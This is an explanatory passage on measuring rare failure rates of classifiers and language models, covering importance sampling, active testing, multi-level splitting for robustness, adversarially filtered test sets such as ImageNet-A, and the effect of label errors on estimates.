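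The simplest way to measure the failure rate is to label inputs drawn at random from real traffic. If the rate is p, estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p labels. That is 33,000 labels in the example and 10 million for a classifier that fails once in 100,000 inputs.

### Weighting the hard inputs back down

Importance sampling needs fewer labels. The tester draws likely failures more often than they occur in traffic, then counts each one for less. If p(x) is the probability of input x in traffic and q(x) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate from M labelled inputs is

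estimate = (1/M) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the tester might use 100 of 1,000 labels on hard inputs. That is ten times their share of traffic, so each hard input gets a weight of 0.1. The other 900 labels go to ordinary inputs, which each get a weight of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. The tester should find about 20 failures among the hard inputs and 0.9 among the ordinary ones. The estimate is then (20 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1)/1,000 = 0.299%, which is the true rate.

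The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. Input x is drawn with probability q(x) and contributes fail(x) · p(x)/q(x), so q cancels and the average is Σ p(x) · fail(x), which is the failure rate by definition. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

| Share of 1,000 labels spent on hard inputs | Average estimate | Standard error (percentage points) | Random labels needed for the same precision |
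|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random sampling) | 0.299% | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.299% | 0.11 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 0.299% | 0.14 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 0.200% | 0.01 | none (the estimate is wrong) |

Using half of the labels on hard inputs is worse than using a tenth. The ordinary inputs still cause a third of the failures, and with only 500 labels the tester will usually find at most one of these failures.

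### When the search never visits a region

The method fails in the last row because the tester never draws an ordinary input. Since q is zero for those inputs, no weight can make up for failures that are never sampled. The estimate settles at 0.200%, with a 95% interval of about 0.175% to 0.225%, which excludes the true rate. Repeating the test would give nearly the same answer, so it would not reveal the error.

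Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, state that q must be above zero wherever an input can both occur and fail. Barely meeting this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the tester draws one ordinary input in every 1,000, so that each has a weight of 990. Nearly every test of 1,000 labels would then estimate the failure rate at about 0.2%, while roughly one in a thousand would include an ordinary failure and estimate it at about 99%. The average over all tests would still be 0.299%, but no single test would give a useful estimate.

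The usual protection is to mix the two ways of drawing inputs. If a share λ of the draws always comes from ordinary traffic, q(x) is at least λ · p(x), and no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10. A failure region that the search missed then gets, on average, at least a tenth as many draws as random sampling would give it. If the region is very small, that may still be too few to find it.

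### Active testing

A tester rarely knows which inputs are hard or how often they fail, so the drawing probabilities have to come from a model. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, worked this out for a pool of N unlabelled inputs from which the tester can afford to label M. At each step the tester draws one input, gets its label and may update the probabilities for the next draw. Because no input is drawn twice, the weight for the m-th draw is slightly different from p/q:

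v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

If every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, which gives the plain average. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, an input drawn first gets a weight of 0.19 if its probability was ten times the uniform one, and 1.90 if it was half. The weights approach 1 as M approaches N, because labelling the whole pool leaves no selection bias to correct.

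The best q is proportional to the loss. For example, if two inputs have losses of 1 and 3, their average loss is 2. Drawing them with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 gives weighted losses of 1/(2 × 1/4) = 2 and 3/(2 × 3/4) = 2, so a single draw gives the exact average. Nobody knows the losses before labelling, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, the surrogate. To measure an error rate, they draw each input in proportion to the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the classifier is wrong.

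The classifier could serve as its own surrogate, but it would give a low probability of error to its confident mistakes, the same mistakes that Bennette's adversarial distance search looks for. On CIFAR-100, using the classifier as its own surrogate underestimated some losses by orders of magnitude. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with a network trained on only 250 images, it did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest making different mistakes from the network, which lets it reveal the network's mistakes.

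For networks trained on full datasets, they used several networks together as the surrogate. To estimate the loss as precisely as random sampling does, they needed about a quarter as many labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The reduction was similar when they estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also gave every input a minimum probability of being sampled, which keeps the weights bounded even when the surrogate is badly wrong.

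These savings don't include the cost of training the surrogate. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, notes that researchers typically assume labelling is the dominant cost and ignore the others. The estimate is also unbiased only for the pool, so a pool of last year's traffic gives an estimate of the failure rate on last year's traffic.

### Learning where the failures concentrate

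Active testing has mostly dealt with classifiers that fail on several inputs in a hundred. Kim and colleagues aimed at much rarer failures, on the scale of "five nines" (99.999% correct). They tested three language models, not classifiers, on school mathematics problems made from templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions, and a model failed a version if most of its answers to that version were wrong.

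The failures were far from evenly spread. On a template about juggling, 82% of the failures of one model, gpt-oss-20b, involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues located such values with the cross-entropy method, which shifts the drawing probabilities towards past failures:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely, and draw a batch of problems.
2. Keep the problems that the model failed and compute each value's share of them, weighting every failure by p/q.
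3. Move the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in ordinary sampling at 10%, 30% or 50% and compute the weighted estimate.

Suppose a blank has ten possible values and one of them accounts for 80% of the failures. The probability of drawing that value rises from 10% to 17% after one round and to about 56% after ten. If 10% of the draws are ordinary ones, the 56% falls to 51%.

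The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 1/156 as many problems as uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. A single value accounted for 81% of the failures there. Most gains were far smaller, often twofold to tenfold, and there was almost none on a template where the same model failed 2.59% of the time and its failures were spread out. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues report the best combinations of batch size and sample size, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

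The failure rates that could be compared corresponded to accuracies closer to 99.9% or 99.99% than to 99.999%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.0328% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%. A benchmark of a thousand questions would be unlikely to distinguish them. When a model never failed in a million draws, its failure rate was below 0.00053% with 99% confidence, but random sampling could have shown that too.

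Kim and colleagues list *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) among earlier work on estimating rare predictions. Their own method relies on filling in blanks, which photographs don't have, so it would be hard to apply to an image classifier. A tester could instead use recorded attributes such as background or lighting, but would need to know how common each one is in traffic to compute the weights.

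### How often does random noise flip an answer?

The earlier searches test whether any small change to an input flips the classifier's answer. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the share of small changes that do. For the linear classifier at (1, 1), an attacker who may move each coordinate by up to 0.3 can always flip the answer. If both coordinates move at random within the same limit, the answer flips only about 0.12% of the time, because the changes that work fill one small corner of the square of allowed changes.

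In a deep network the share can be far smaller, and importance sampling copes badly with inputs made of thousands of numbers. If q is off by a factor of just 1.01 for each of 3,072 independent pixel values, all in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 19 trillion. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting instead, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random changes to the input and compute the classifier's margin after each.
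2. Keep the tenth with the smallest margins. The largest margin in this group becomes the first level, and a random change reaches it with probability 0.1.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin back above the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the answer flips, and multiply the probabilities.

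If the search passes four levels and 30% of the last group flip the answer, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. If the running product falls below a preset minimum, the search stops and returns zero.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that the network violates, for some input, 172 of the 500 properties that earlier researchers had written for it. Random sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of these violations. Splitting found all 172 and raised no false alarms on the other 328 properties, and it typically took about 3 seconds per property instead of 3 minutes. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where it agreed with random sampling wherever the flips were common enough to check.

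The search needs the classifier's scores but no labels. Its result depends on how the tester samples changes to the input, and uniform noise poorly represents both the changes in ordinary traffic and those an attacker would make. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest input that flips the prediction may matter more when an adversary chooses the input, and that their method can miss flips confined to a tiny region.

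*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a recent version, replaces the margin with a measure of how close an input's embedding is to those of known failures. On MNIST, where random sampling could supply the true misclassification rate, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a carefully tuned version of the older method, which counted too many failures. But it needs labelled failures to start from, so it may give low scores to kinds of failure that nobody has collected yet.

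### Test sets filtered to defeat a model

Many published test sets consist of hard inputs with no weights attached. One of the best known is ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) collected them to fool a network called ResNet-50. For the class "dragonfly", they downloaded 81,413 photographs. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925. They then kept at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand.

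A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal images of the same classes. The 2.17% doesn't measure accuracy on typical images, because ImageNet-A contains only images selected for being hard. Its dragonfly images, for example, are 80 chosen from 81,413. The first filter kept 11% of the dragonfly images, but that isn't a failure rate either, because the filter kept an image only if every crop was misclassified, and some of the users' tags may have been wrong.

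Filtering a test set by one classifier's errors also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 10% of inputs wrong and share half of those errors. A scores 0% and B scores 50% on a test made of A's errors, and the scores are reversed on a test made of B's errors. Importance weighting can't correct a test made of A's errors, because the sampling distribution q is zero for every input that A gets right, so the mistakes only B makes never appear.

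Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering out the test examples a model already gets right rewards researchers for building models that are different but not better. A new model can top the leaderboard by making its mistakes on different examples. They also point out that filtering can remove all the examples that test a skill if the filtering model already has that skill.

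Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on four language-understanding tests. To build each filtered set, they trained many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one of 18 models, the "adversary", removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process.

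Stronger adversaries lowered the scores of nearly all the models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, and none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest adversary. Chance is about 33%. Models did much worse when they were built on the same pretrained model as the adversary, even though the two were trained separately. The ranking of the others also changed with the adversary. Some of this is probably noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few examples could reorder them. On the two multiple-choice tests, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

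Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their photographs also fool networks that were not used to filter them. DenseNet-121 scored around 2%, and DeiT-base, which has a quite different design, scored 28.2%. They estimate that people get about 90% right, and they chose classes for which a mistake would be glaring. They argue that ordinary ImageNet photographs are too easy and let a network succeed through shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the pasture. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) makes a similar case. People wrote its examples to fool a model, looking for ones that another person would still classify correctly, and a verification step checked them.

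These are good arguments that the models share weaknesses, which an average over easy images would hide, but they don't show how often those weaknesses matter in use. The higher scores of newer designs are also hard to interpret, because a network may do better on ImageNet-A by being more accurate or by being less like ResNet-50. Filtering the same photographs with a different network would help to separate these explanations. Bowman and Dahl agree that hard examples are useful when their labels are reliable, since a test of moderate size can then detect differences between good models.

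Phang and colleagues found that filtering made this last condition harder to meet. The filtered sets contained disproportionately many examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the most contested labels.

### When the labels are worse than the classifier

Weighting corrects for how the tester chose the inputs, but not for wrong labels. By the earlier arithmetic for spurious errors, wrong labels on 1% of the inputs add nearly a percentage point to an accurate classifier's apparent failure rate.

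| True failure rate | Apparent rate with 1% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.94% |
| 0.3% | 1.29% |
| 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 0.003% | 1.00% |

When the true failure rate is well below the label error rate, the estimate mostly reflects label errors. The classifier in the last row fails a hundredth as often as the one in the second row, but its apparent failure rate is less than a quarter lower. Labelling more inputs narrows the interval around the estimate but does not correct this bias.

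Importance sampling can make the problem harder to notice. If 1% of the labels were wrong in the earlier test with 100 hard inputs and 900 ordinary ones, the tester would find about 30 apparent failures, of which about 10 would be label errors. Most of the label errors would be among the ordinary inputs, which have a weight of 1.1, while most of the real failures would be among the hard inputs, which have a weight of 0.1. The label errors would therefore be a third of the apparent failures but make up about three-quarters of the estimated failure rate.

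This suggests rechecking the failures with the largest weights first. In the example, about ten ordinary inputs account for nearly all of the excess, so a few minutes of relabelling would lower the estimate from 1.29% to about 0.3%. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study that did something similar for GSM8K, the mathematics test behind their templates. After the labels were corrected, the best models of the time still failed about 0.1% of the problems.

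To find hidden failures, where the classifier agrees with a wrong label, the tester has to relabel a random sample of the inputs the classifier seemed to get right. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those inputs are hidden failures takes about 30,000 relabelled inputs with no hidden failures found, and the relabellers' own error rate would have to be below 1 in 10,000.
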